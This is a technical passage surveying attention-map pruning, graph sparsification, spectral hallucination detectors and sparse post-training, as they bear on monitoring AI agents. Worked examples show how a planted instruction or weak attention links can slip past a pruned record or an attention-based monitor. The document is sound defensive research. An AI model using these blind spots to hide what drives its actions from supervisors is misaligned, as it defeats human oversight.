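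| Measured by | Model and text length | Links kept per position | Tail mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tzachristas and colleagues | BERT, 128 tokens | 16 strongest | 16% |
| Tzachristas and colleagues | BERT, 512 tokens | 16 strongest | 26% |
| Fan and Tan | GPT-2, 1,024 tokens | 32 strongest | 20% |
| Fan and Tan | GPT-2, 1,024 tokens | 32 in a fixed window | 63% |
| Fan and Tan | GPT-2, 1,024 tokens | 32 at random | 97% |
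| Deshmukh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, about 2,300 tokens | 256 strongest | about 5% in most heads |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 tokens | strongest 1% | 9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 tokens | 1% chosen by HashAttention | 29% |

In the last two rows, HashAttention's imperfect search left out three times as much weight as an exact top-k rule with the same budget.

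Tail mass also varies widely between positions and between heads, which an average conceals. In BERT at 512 tokens, the average tail mass was 26 percent, but at one position in twenty it was about 80 percent or more. In a separate test on paragraphs averaging 15 tokens, keeping the tail mass within 1 percent required practically every link in one head but only one or two in another.

Keeping the tail that small takes many links in longer texts as well. BERT needed an average of 206 of the 512 positions, or 40 percent. Tzachristas and colleagues offer a simple model of why a fixed k gets worse with length. If the scores in a row follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the share of links needed for a tail mass of ε is about

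k/n = 1 − Φ(σ + Φ⁻¹(ε))

Here n is the number of positions, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the share is 25 percent, whatever the length. Real attention scores have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Stream's case studies pruned 90 to 99 percent of the links. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, keeping exactly the strongest 10 percent left out 3.2 percent of the weight, and keeping the strongest 1 percent left out 9 percent. So even a perfect search for the strongest links would have left out more than the 2 percent in the missed-alarm example.

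### Evidence that the tail is often harmless

Models can nevertheless do well without the weak links. Deshmukh and colleagues restricted Llama 3.1 8B to its strongest links in every layer after the first. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the model scored about as well with 2.5 percent of the tokens as it did with full attention.

This result is consistent with the identity, since the dropped values may have nearly the same average as the kept ones, or later layers may not use the difference. It is good evidence that exact top-k loses little that the model needs for ordinary question answering.

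It's weaker evidence about monitoring because the test scores only the model's answers, which can stay the same even when a head's output moves by 0.2 along a direction associated with deception.

### Sampling the tail

One remedy is to keep a random sample of the weak links and increase their weights to account for the rest. If a method keeps m of the N weak links, it multiplies each kept weight by N/m, which makes the estimated total correct on average.

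Keeping a few of the weak links and scaling up their weights works well when the weak links are similar. Suppose the 2 percent tail in the missed-alarm example consists of 1,000 links of equal weight, each with a value of 10. Any ten of them, with their weights multiplied by 100, reproduce the full reading of 0.2.

Now suppose one of the 1,000 links leads to a planted instruction, with a weight of 0.01 and a value of 20 along the monitored direction. The other 999 share the remaining 0.01 equally and have a value of 0. The full output is again 0.2. A sample of ten links misses the instruction 99 times out of 100, giving a reading of 0. When the sample includes it, the instruction's weight grows a hundredfold and the reading jumps to about 10. The reading is wrong in both cases, even though the sampling is unbiased.

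Yu and colleagues found the same problem in practice. When Llama 3.1 8B could read 1 percent of a 32,000-token text, the sample had a 0.5 percent chance of including the heaviest unread link. They also worked out how much sampling distorts the individual weights. Simply dropping the tail produces a distortion of τ. Sampling produces an expected distortion of

2τ(1 − m/N)

Links left out of the sample lose their weight, and the sampled links gain the same amount on average, so a small sample nearly doubles the distortion. This applies to the weights before rescaling, and the error in the output doesn't necessarily double.

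Graph sparsifiers also sample and reweight edges, but they favour edges with high effective resistance over edges that have many substitutes. Effective resistance measures how poorly two nodes are connected.

### Summarising the tail with proxies

A proxy is one artificial link that replaces a group of dropped links. It carries the group's average value, and its score is the group's average score plus the logarithm of the number of links. The added logarithm makes a proxy for 1,000 equal links count as much as the 1,000 links together. The branch summaries in *Recursive Sparse Attention* serve a similar purpose.

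OpenAttention, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, builds such proxies while the model runs:

1. It sorts the earlier tokens into clusters, 64 of them in the version that reads 1 percent, so that tokens in a cluster tend to get similar scores.
2. For each new query, it estimates how much error each cluster's proxy would cause, based on the cluster's total weight and the spread of its scores.
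3. It reads the strongest tokens individually, with most of the extra reading going to clusters with a high estimated error.
4. It represents the unread tokens of each cluster by a proxy.

On seven difficult long-text tasks, the model scored 86.3 when reading 1 percent of the text and 87.0 with full attention. HashAttention, which drops the weak links, scored 48.2.

Two of the tasks show what the different methods recover. One asks for the most frequent words in a text, which depends on many links together. The other asks for one planted item among many similar ones, which depends on a few particular links. These are the scores when the model reads 5 percent:

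| Treatment of the tail | Frequent words | One planted item |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 93.3 | 100 |
| Dropped (HashAttention) | 87.3 | 50.5 |
| Sampled (vAttention, using HashAttention's search) | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| Proxies, using HashAttention's search | 92.8 | 63.0 |
| Complete OpenAttention | 92.2 | 99.5 |

Sampling improved the word counts but made it harder to find the planted item, partly because it left less reading for strong links. Proxies helped with both tasks, but proxies alone still missed the planted item more than a third of the time. The rest of the gain came from a better search and reading the right tokens individually.

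Averaging can hide a link by diluting its value and, if its score is far above the others in its group, by making the proxy's total weight wrong. In the planted-instruction example, a single proxy for all 1,000 links would have a weight of about 0.01 instead of 0.02, because one high score barely changes the average. Its value would be 20/1,000 = 0.02, so the monitor would read about 0.0002 when the true output is 0.2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that one of their error limits can fail for clusters with rare, unusually high scores. Step 3 exists partly to find such clusters, but its error estimate ignores the values. A version that included values scored slightly lower, 86.0 against 86.3, on tasks that didn't involve monitoring.

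If all the scores in a group are equal, the proxy reproduces the group's total exactly, no matter how unusual one of the values is, so the alarm goes off as it should. But the record shows only which group triggered it, and a group may contain hundreds of tokens from different parts of the text.

### Finding the missing total by subtraction

Someone who prunes only the saved record can compute the dropped links' contribution exactly instead of estimating it. The deployed model has already computed each head's output with every link in place, so subtracting the kept links' contributions, at their original weights, leaves the contribution of the dropped ones. This requires the head's output and, for each row, the sum that the softmax divides by, which FlashAttention computes anyway. For a single monitored direction, the record needs only one additional number per head and position.

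In the planted-instruction example, the subtraction would give the missing 0.2 but not show which link was dropped. A supervisor could find the link by recomputing that one row in full. Some serving systems evict entries from the KV cache, so this is possible only if the keys and values still exist or the supervisor can run the text again.

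## What graph sparsification theory protects

Random sampling can easily miss a single unusual weak link. Researchers who work on large networks have studied a similar problem since the 1990s. They reduce a graph to a sparsifier, a graph with fewer edges that provably keeps a stated property of the original. Their sampling rules favour edges that have no substitute, even very weak ones. An attention map is also a weighted graph, but whether these guarantees protect its weak links depends on which property the sparsifier keeps.

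### Cuts and the Laplacian

The oldest guarantee concerns cuts, which divide the nodes of a graph into two groups. A cut's value is the total weight of the edges between the groups. In 1996, Benczúr and Karger showed how to reduce any undirected graph with n nodes to roughly n log n / ε² reweighted edges while keeping the value of every cut within a factor of 1 ± ε. With ε = 0.1, a cut of value 50 ends up between 45 and 55.

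Spielman and Teng later introduced a stronger version, the spectral sparsifier. Give each node u any number x_u, and add up the following over all edges:

sum of w_uv (x_u − x_v)²

If every node is assigned 0 or 1, the sum is the total weight of the edges between the nodes assigned 0 and the nodes assigned 1, which is the value of a cut. A spectral sparsifier keeps the sum within a factor of 1 ± ε for every choice of numbers, not only zeros and ones.

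The sum has a compact form, xᵀLx, where L is the graph's Laplacian matrix:

L = D − A

A is the table of edge weights, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's total edge weight. If L̃ is the Laplacian of the smaller graph, the guarantee is

(1 − ε) xᵀLx ≤ xᵀL̃x ≤ (1 + ε) xᵀLx  for all x

It also keeps every eigenvalue of L within the same factor. These eigenvalues, which together form the graph's spectrum, describe how well connected the graph is. For example, they determine how quickly heat would spread through it, and a very small second eigenvalue means the graph has a bottleneck.

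### Sampling by effective resistance

Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances*, found a simple way to build spectral sparsifiers. They treat the graph as an electrical network in which an edge of weight w is a resistor with resistance 1/w. The effective resistance R of an edge is the voltage between its two ends when one unit of current enters at one end and leaves at the other. It is low when the current has many other routes. In terms of the Laplacian, for an edge between u and v,

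R_uv = (e_u − e_v)ᵀ L⁺ (e_u − e_v)

where e_u is a vector with a 1 in position u and zeros elsewhere, and L⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing L has to an inverse. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It calculates weight times effective resistance, w_e R_e, for every edge e.
2. It picks an edge at random with probability p_e = w_e R_e / (n − 1). These probabilities sum to 1 because the products w_e R_e add up to n − 1 in any connected graph.
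3. It adds the edge to the new graph with weight w_e / (q p_e), where q is the planned number of draws. This makes the new Laplacian correct on average.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made q draws, adding up the weights of edges that it picks more than once.

Spielman and Srivastava proved that, when n is large and ε is not too small, setting q to a suitable constant times n log n / ε² produces a spectral sparsifier with probability at least one half.

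The product w_e R_e is the probability that a random spanning tree, a loop-free set of edges connecting all the nodes, contains edge e, so it lies between 0 and 1. Baumann and Zöcklein (2026), in *Parallel Spectral Graph Sparsification via Low Diameter Decompositions*, call it the leverage score. They use a variant that decides on each edge separately, keeping it with probability at least a constant times w_e R_e log n / ε², capped at 1. An edge with a leverage score of 1 is therefore always kept at any useful accuracy. They also note that every graph has a spectral sparsifier with only about n/ε² edges.

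These edge counts save nothing on short texts. A map of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 edges between different positions. With ε = 0.1, n log n / ε² is about 690,000 even without the constant factor. At 100,000 tokens, the formula gives 115 million, or 2.3 percent of the five billion edges. But calculating the leverage scores takes time roughly proportional to the number of edges, so someone would first have to compute all five billion attention weights, which Stream's search is designed to avoid.

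### A weak bridge and a hub

Resistance sampling can keep weak edges that a weight threshold removes. *Dynamics-preserving graph sparsification* (Fitz-Gibbon, Jerdee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network of 18 nodes in three tightly knit groups joined by a few weak edges. In the full network, heat first evens out within each group and then between the groups. Removing the weak edges disconnects the groups, so they never reach a common temperature. Resistance sampling is more likely to keep these edges because few other paths connect the groups. Researchers routinely make the error of discarding weak edges from networks of brain regions and of genes.

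A smaller example shows the arithmetic. Two triangles, with edges of weight 1, are joined by a single link of weight 0.01 between nodes a and b:

```
   c                e
   | \            / |
   |  a --0.01-- b  |
   | /            \ |
   d                f
```

The link between a and b has a resistance of 1/0.01 = 100, and current has no other route, so its leverage score is 0.01 × 100 = 1. In a triangle, current can take the direct edge or go round the other two, which together conduct half as well. The total conductance is 1.5, so the effective resistance is 1/1.5 = 2/3, and the leverage score is also 2/3. The leverage scores of the six triangle edges and the bridge add up to 5, one less than the number of nodes, as expected. The bridge is the edge most likely to be kept, even though it has one hundredth of the weight of any other edge.

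Now add a hub h, joined to both a and b by edges of weight 1. The route through h has a conductance of 1/2, so the total conductance between a and b is 0.51. The leverage score of the weak link falls to 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. With 20 draws, far fewer than the theorem requires, the chances of keeping each edge are:

| Edge | Weight | Leverage score | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak link, without the hub | 0.01 | 1 | 99% |
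| Triangle edge, without the hub | 1 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Weak link, with the hub | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6% |
| Triangle edge, with the hub | 1 | 0.67 | 91% |
| Hub edge | 1 | 0.99 | 97% |

By the theory's standard, dropping the weak link is now harmless, because it only lowers the value of the cut between the left triangle and everything else from 1.01 to 1.00.

An attention sink is a hub of this kind. Suppose two positions each give 60 percent of their attention to the first token. The route through that token has a conductance of 0.3, so a direct link of weight 0.002 between the two positions has a leverage score of at most 0.002/0.302, or about 0.7 percent. Other routes between them can only lower the score. In a head with a strong sink, nearly every weak link has a low leverage score, so resistance sampling will probably drop any given one.

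However, the route through the sink exists only if the direction of the links is ignored, so the model can't use it. Both positions read from the first token, but the first token reads from neither, so it can't carry information from one position to the other.

One workaround is to store the sink's weights separately and calculate resistances on the rest of the graph. This would raise the scores of some weak links, but full stops and other tokens that receive a lot of attention can also act as hubs.

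Resistance sampling can also fail when very few edges remain. Fitz-Gibbon and colleagues tested it on the 205-node nervous system of a sea squirt larva, and at one setting it took an average of 64 attempts to produce a connected graph. Their method starts from a spanning tree, which guarantees a connected result, and then chooses edges to minimise the error in how heat spreads over time. Its error is often several times smaller than that of resistance sampling, and up to a hundred times smaller on networks with strongly separated groups. In exchange, it gives up accuracy on changes that die out almost at once. The method is slow on large networks and works only for undirected graphs with positive weights, so it isn't ready for attention maps. But a similar approach could suit monitoring if the error could be defined by what the monitor needs to detect.

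### Attention runs one way

In a directed graph, the value of a cut counts only the edges from one group to the other. This is the natural measure of how much one part of a text drew on another, but no sparsifier can preserve all directed cuts of an attention map.

To see why, draw each position twice, once as a key that others read from and once as a query that reads. Every link then runs from a key to a query. The proof takes three steps:

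1. For any link from key k to query q, let S contain k and every query except q.
2. A link that leaves S must start at k, the only key in S, and end at q, the only query outside it. The link from k to q is therefore the only one that leaves S.
3. Without that link, the value of the cut falls from a positive number to zero, which is outside any factor of 1 ± ε with ε below 1. The sparsifier must keep the link, and the same argument applies to every other link.

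In the "Do not delete" example, the group made up of the key "not" and the queries "Do" and "not" has one outgoing link, from "not" to "delete", with weight 0.09. Dropping that link breaks the guarantee, however small its weight.

The argument is well known in graph theory. Sachdeva, Thudi and Zhao (2023), in *Better Sparsifiers for Directed Eulerian Graphs*, conclude from it that arbitrary directed graphs have no useful cut sparsifiers. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsification of Directed Graphs via Cut Balance*, point out that the limit also applies to any compact data structure that lets someone approximately recover all the cut values.

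#### Balanced graphs

Directed sparsifiers exist for Eulerian graphs, in which the weight entering each node equals the weight leaving it. Every cut in such a graph has the same value in both directions. One method breaks most of the graph into short cycles. For each cycle, it either deletes the clockwise edges and doubles the weights of the others, or does the reverse, with equal probability. Both choices keep every node in balance. Sachdeva and colleagues showed that this method can reduce the number of edges to a count proportional to n log³ n / ε².

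Attention maps are far from balanced. In "Do not delete", without counting self-loops, the first word sends out a total weight of 1.17 and receives none, while the last word receives 0.76 and sends out none. The guarantee for the coin-tossing method therefore doesn't cover attention maps.

Cen and colleagues studied the cases in between. They call a graph β-balanced if no cut has more than β times as much weight in one direction as in the other, and they found that a sparsifier's size must grow in proportion to β. In a causal map, where each position reads only from itself and earlier ones, all the weight between the first t tokens and the rest runs forwards, which makes β infinite. Their sparsifiers can still preserve the balanced cuts of an unbalanced graph. But a supervisor is likely to care about the cut between everything an agent has read and everything it does afterwards, which is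 completely one-sided.

#### Drawing each position once

The three-step proof relies on drawing each position twice. If each position appears only once, a causal map has exactly one directed edge between every pair of nodes, a shape that mathematicians call a tournament. Yoshida (2026), in *Beyond Cut Balance*, proved in September that every tournament with equal weights has a directed sparsifier with about n/ε³ edges, ignoring logarithmic factors. His guarantee covers more than cuts. It preserves the sum

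sum of w_uv (x_u − x_v)², counting only edges along which x falls

for every choice of numbers x. Tournaments can satisfy this even though they may be completely unbalanced. Perfectly balanced Eulerian graphs, by contrast, can require about n^1.5 edges for the same guarantee, although about n suffice for their cuts.

The tournament result doesn't apply to attention maps because their weights are far from equal. Suppose the tokens in the first half of a text attend almost only to themselves, and those in the second half attend almost only to the first half. The remaining weights are close to zero, so the graph is effectively one-way again, and by the proof a sparsifier must keep about half of all the links.

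This is a worst case, and few monitors need every directed cut. If a supervisor only wants to know how much attention each position pays to the system prompt, the user's messages and each document, the record can store those totals exactly. With ten sources and 100,000 tokens, that is one million numbers per head instead of five billion. The supervisor has to mark where each source begins and ends before pruning, and can't later break a total down by sentence. Some researchers study deception using networks whose nodes are attention heads and whose edges measure correlation. The standard theory fits these networks better because correlation has no direction.

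### Connectivity and content

Even where direction doesn't matter, the guarantee covers how well nodes are connected and ignores what the links carry. If "Do not delete" is treated as an undirected graph, its links have these scores:

| Link | Attention weight | Leverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Do – delete | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Do – not | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| not – delete | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The link from "not" supplies 89 percent of the output at the third position, yet resistance sampling is most likely to drop it because the graph has another path through "Do". Changing the value vectors would change the output completely but leave every leverage score the same.

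A guarantee about cuts can also be too coarse for a question about two particular parts of the text. Take the monitor that raises an alarm when more than 5 percent of an agent's attention goes to a web page, in a case where forty weak links add up to 8 percent. To recover that 0.08 from undirected cuts, let S be the acting position and T the web page:

weight between S and T = (cut(S) + cut(T) − cut(S and T together)) / 2

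Suppose cut(S) is 1 and cut(T) is 30, so the third cut is 30.84. With ε = 0.1, the errors in the three cuts could together put the result off by 3.1, almost forty times the quantity being measured. Guaranteeing the alarm would require an ε of about 0.001, and at that value the formula n log n / ε² gives more links than a map of 100,000 tokens contains.

#### A guarantee for computed features

Srinivasa, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a result about content in *Fast Graph Attention Networks Using Effective Resistance Based Graph Sparsification*. Graph attention networks use attention to classify the nodes of a given graph, such as researchers linked by joint papers. The paper's method, FastGAT, samples the graph's edges by effective resistance and computes attention only along the sampled edges. It therefore removes links inside the model rather than pruning a record of what the model did.

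For one layer, they showed that the difference between the features computed with the full graph and those computed with the pruned one is at most

6ε × ‖L_norm‖ × ‖HW‖

H holds the input features of all the nodes, W is the layer's weight matrix, and L_norm is a rescaled Laplacian whose size is at most 2. FastGAT cut computing time and memory use by up to a factor of ten. On a graph of Reddit posts with 57 million edges, the standard network ran out of memory, while FastGAT achieved an F1 score of 0.93 (a combined measure of precision and recall).

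The bound is weak for monitoring because it limits only the combined error over all nodes. With 10,000 nodes whose transformed features each have length 1, ‖HW‖ is 100. Even at ε = 0.01, the combined error may be as large as 6 × 0.01 × 2 × 100 = 12. Because the norm sums squared errors, this is 0.12 per node if the error is spread evenly. But the bound also allows almost all of the error to fall on a few nodes and completely change their features, and one of those nodes could be the position where an agent decides to act. The classification results average over many nodes, so they don't rule this out.

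### Monitors that read the spectrum

Some detectors use graph statistics directly and ignore content. Researchers have tested them mainly on hallucinations, fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that hallucinations involve a bottleneck in information flow and that the Laplacian's eigenvalues would reveal it.

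Their method, LapEigvals, uses L = D − A, where A is the attention map and D holds the average attention each token receives from the positions that can read it. Causal masking leaves every entry above the diagonal at zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries, so nobody has to calculate a spectrum:

eigenvalue for token i = average attention received by i − attention from i to itself

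In "Do not delete", "Do" receives attention weights of 1.00 from itself and 0.50 and 0.67 from the other two words, an average of 0.72. Its eigenvalue is that average minus the weight it gives itself, or −0.28. The eigenvalues of "not" and "delete" are −0.21 and 0.

LapEigvals takes the largest few values from each head and trains a simple classifier on them. Binkowski and colleagues measured its AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across six question sets, and LapEigvals beat the other attention-based methods on five of them.

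In a follow-up, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found a simpler explanation than bottlenecks. The average attention a token receives is the standard measure of an attention sink, so the eigenvalues are sink scores minus self-attention. Their detector, SinkProbe, uses only the largest sink scores and had the best result in 23 of 28 model-dataset combinations. Most of the benefit came from the top few sinks in each head. The strongest was usually at the start of the text, while lower-ranked ones were often in the model's answer. The signal also seemed to come mainly from sinks with long value vectors, which add real content to the output. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that sinks cause hallucinations.

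This signal should survive top-k pruning fairly well, because links to a strong sink are among the strongest in most rows. Deleting sinks from the record as uninformative would destroy the signal. Pruning can also distort the result of the LapEigvals formula, which averages over the non-zero entries in a column. Suppose a token receives a weight of 0.9 from one position and almost nothing from 999 others. Its average is about 0.0009 in the full map. After pruning sets the other entries to zero, its average is 0.9, and an ordinary token looks like a powerful sink. To avoid this, the record has to keep the original number of positions to divide by.

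#### Blindness to direction

In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) proved a limit on a broad class of spectral detectors. They rescale each attention map by the total weight at each query and key to get a matrix M, then split it into two parts:

M = (M + Mᵀ)/2 + (M − Mᵀ)/2

M is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that changes sign when every link is reversed. Any detector that uses only the singular values of M, or only the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, gives the same result for M and its transpose Mᵀ. The smallest example has two tokens and one link. If the second token reads from the first, M has a single 1 below the diagonal, and if the first reads from the second, the 1 is above it. Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0.

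Dahlem and colleagues include LapEigvals among the blind methods, but its published formula does not fit the theorem. The formula uses the attention each token receives, and reversing the links turns this into the attention each token gives. For example, if the first of two tokens attends only to itself and the second gives 0.9 of its attention to the first and 0.1 to itself, the formula produces −0.05 and 0. For the reversed map, it produces 0 and 0.4.

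The theorem also matters less in practice for causal models than its name suggests, because the mask already fixes the direction of every link and nobody needs the spectrum to find it. A bigger loss for monitoring is that a list of singular values, or of sorted sink scores, contains no positions. Such a list may show that attention is unusually concentrated, but not whether it is concentrated on the user's request or on an instruction in a web page.

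The undirected theory does protect detectors in the blind class. A spectral sparsifier of the graph with separate key and query nodes approximately preserves both the eigenvalues these detectors use and the total attention each token receives, because that total is the value of the cut around a single key. These detectors could therefore still work on a record produced by resistance sampling, even though it loses particular links.

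#### Answer length

A detector can appear to recognise hallucinations when it is really measuring length. In HaluEval, a widely used test set, the hallucinated answers are usually longer than the correct ones. Dahlem and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Many attention statistics change with text length, so they also reflect this difference.

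To control for answer length, they compared answers of similar length and removed any remaining linear relationship with length, which lowered some scores by as much as 0.28. Their best spectral features still scored 0.62 to 0.84, but on TruthfulQA all the methods they compared scored close to chance. On five newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the features scored 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval. Length control is least reliable on HaluEval because almost all the shortest answers are correct and almost all the longest are hallucinated.

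These scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the correct labels to decide whether a high or a low value should count as a warning, and the right choice varied between datasets. One feature was conductance, the share of a group of nodes' weight that crosses to the rest of the graph, measured for the group where that share is smallest. Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval, meaning that attention was bottlenecked, and high conductance on MedHallu, meaning that it was spread widely. A monitor calibrated on one dataset would tend to flag the answers that weren't hallucinated in the other.

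The 0.96 figure doesn't apply directly to LapEigvals and SinkProbe. Dahlem and colleagues had models read answers supplied with the test sets, while both Binkowski papers scored answers the models wrote themselves. Both methods also average over positions, which reduces the effect of length. But their main results don't compare answers of equal length, so part of their accuracy may still come from length.

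Dahlem and colleagues also compared each map with randomised versions that preserved the total attention each token received. In this test, conductance's score fell to 0.51–0.57, close to chance, while the second singular value still scored 0.72–0.80. Much of what conductance detects is therefore how much attention each token receives, as with SinkProbe. A record can store these totals exactly, using one number per token per head. For Gemma 3 4B at 100,000 tokens, the totals take up about 54 MB and the full maps 5.44 TB.

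## Retraining a model to use fewer links

A pruned record leaves out links that the model used. If the model instead learns to work with very few links, researchers can record all of them. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) teach an already trained model to do this through a further round of training, which they call sparse post-training.

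### Gates, a penalty and a cap on loss

Sparse post-training adds three things to ordinary training:

1. Every link gets a gate, which is either open or closed. The gate is open with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the link's score. A closed gate sets the link's attention weight to exactly zero.
2. A penalty applies to the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of σ(s) over all links.
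3. A cap τ limits the prediction loss. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat.

Training then minimises

expected open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

During training, the multiplier λ rises automatically while the loss is above the cap, which gives accurate prediction more weight. When the loss is below the cap, λ falls and the penalty closes more gates.

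In the "Do not delete" example, the scores at the third position are 2, 0 and 1, so the gates are open with probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.73, and the expected number of open gates is 2.11. Closing the gate to "Do" changes the output only slightly, from (0.31, 0.90) to (0.24, 0.90). Closing the gate to "not" sets the second number to 0. If later layers need that number, this raises the loss, so training favors keeping "not" and dropping "Do". Top-k with k = 2 keeps "Do" and drops "not", because it selects links by attention weight alone.

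Draye and colleagues object to top-k because someone has to choose k, and because every head then keeps the same number of links whatever the text. A gated head, by contrast, can open many links at one position and none at the next.

A head can close all its gates because the method doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. It therefore has less need to use the first token as an attention sink, which may explain a side effect that Draye and colleagues found in GPT-2. The original model attends heavily to the first token in most of its layers, while the retrained one barely attends to it from the sixth of its twelve layers on. Hallucination detectors that measure sink strength, such as SinkProbe, would have little signal to use in those layers.

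Closed links still have some influence. The softmax covers all positions before the gates apply, so a high score on a closed link lowers the weights of the open links. A record of the open links shows where all the content came from, but not everything that determined how much came from each position.

### Results on GPT-2 and OLMo-7B

Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each on a single GPU. Retraining took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B.

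| Model | Text length | Original loss | Cap | Final loss | Active links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links in each head, and 0.22 percent of them is about five. Top-k can't keep that few, since even k = 1 keeps one link per position, or 64 in all. At 512 tokens, 0.44 percent is about 580 links, slightly more than one per position.

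OLMo-7B kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test on longer texts, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one with gates and one without, on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The gated version used about 0.4 percent of its links and found 91.9 percent of the items planted in the text, compared with 91.8 percent for the ungated version.

At that length, 0.4 percent is about 16 links per position. If the share stayed the same at 100,000 tokens, each head would have 20 million active links. A complete record of these links would be far smaller than the full maps, but it would still grow with the square of the text's length.

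The retrained models are also easier to analyse. A circuit is a set of components that accounts for one behaviour, and Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that explained 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The circuit for copying a repeated sequence had 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the retrained one. On other tasks, such as working out which of two people received a gift, the retrained models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

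When GPT-2 completed the sentence "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the influence from "large" to the answer in the retrained model, compared with more than forty in the original. Such analyses took minutes instead of hours because closed links pass on nothing and need no checking. Retraining would likewise help a supervisor find out which document led an agent to act.

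### Training with few weights from the start

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained new models in which nearly all weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

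The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks for them. Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They froze every pruned component at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits found in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

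The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another registers its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A model with few weights can still use many attention links. To count nested brackets, one such model uses a head that attends almost equally to every earlier token and averages a signal for open brackets. Each link is weak, and the count depends on all of them. A top-k record of this head would show only a few arbitrary tokens.

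Gao and colleagues used their understanding of this circuit to predict that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model use too few closing brackets. The model did fail this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that the ordinary models count in a similar way.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models. Sparse post-training needs much less computing power, but it leaves the weights dense, so the computation between attention layers stays as hard to interpret as before.

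### Circuits that mislead

Even in a sparse model, pruning down to a single circuit can misrepresent how the model works. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the OpenAI work on three tasks in English and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then checked whether these circuits do what the unpruned sparse model does.

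In one task, the model has to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The head involved normally attends strongly to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still got the answer right because the remaining value vectors were large only at names, so a reader couldn't tell from the circuit that the head normally attends to the name.

Drori also made up a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning left a circuit that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

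Drori's third check is the most relevant to safety. The prompts mentioned two people, and the model had to pick the pronoun for the first. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the unpruned model got 81 percent of those cases right. A circuit can therefore pass every test on the data used to find it and still lack a behaviour the model shows elsewhere.

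Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. He also switched components off completely, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, which he suspects gives more faithful circuits. Draye and colleagues also build their circuits by keeping the top-ranked components, so those circuits need similar checks. Recording all open links avoids this problem because it involves no further pruning.

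### How far the new model resembles the old one

If a developer deploys the retrained model, its attention maps show the links it uses. How well it matches the original matters only when the original stays in service and the retrained model is used to study it.

Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2 with its retrained version. On two tasks, about 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both models. They also compared the active links in each retrained head with an equal number of the strongest links in the corresponding original head. Only 5 to 10 percent matched, against 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads. They consider this unsurprising because retraining is meant to reorganise the computation, not to preserve the old circuit.

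The figure for links probably overstates the difference between the two models, because many of the original's strongest links lead to attention sinks, which mostly disappear in retraining. A comparison by contribution might show more agreement. Even so, the retrained model's links are not a reliable list of the original's important ones.

Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. The original may contain a deception circuit even if none is found in the stand-in. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related weakness in simplified versions of trained models, which behaved like the originals on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, such as code in a new programming language. The simplified versions often did worse on the unfamiliar data, so they can lack abilities the originals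 have.

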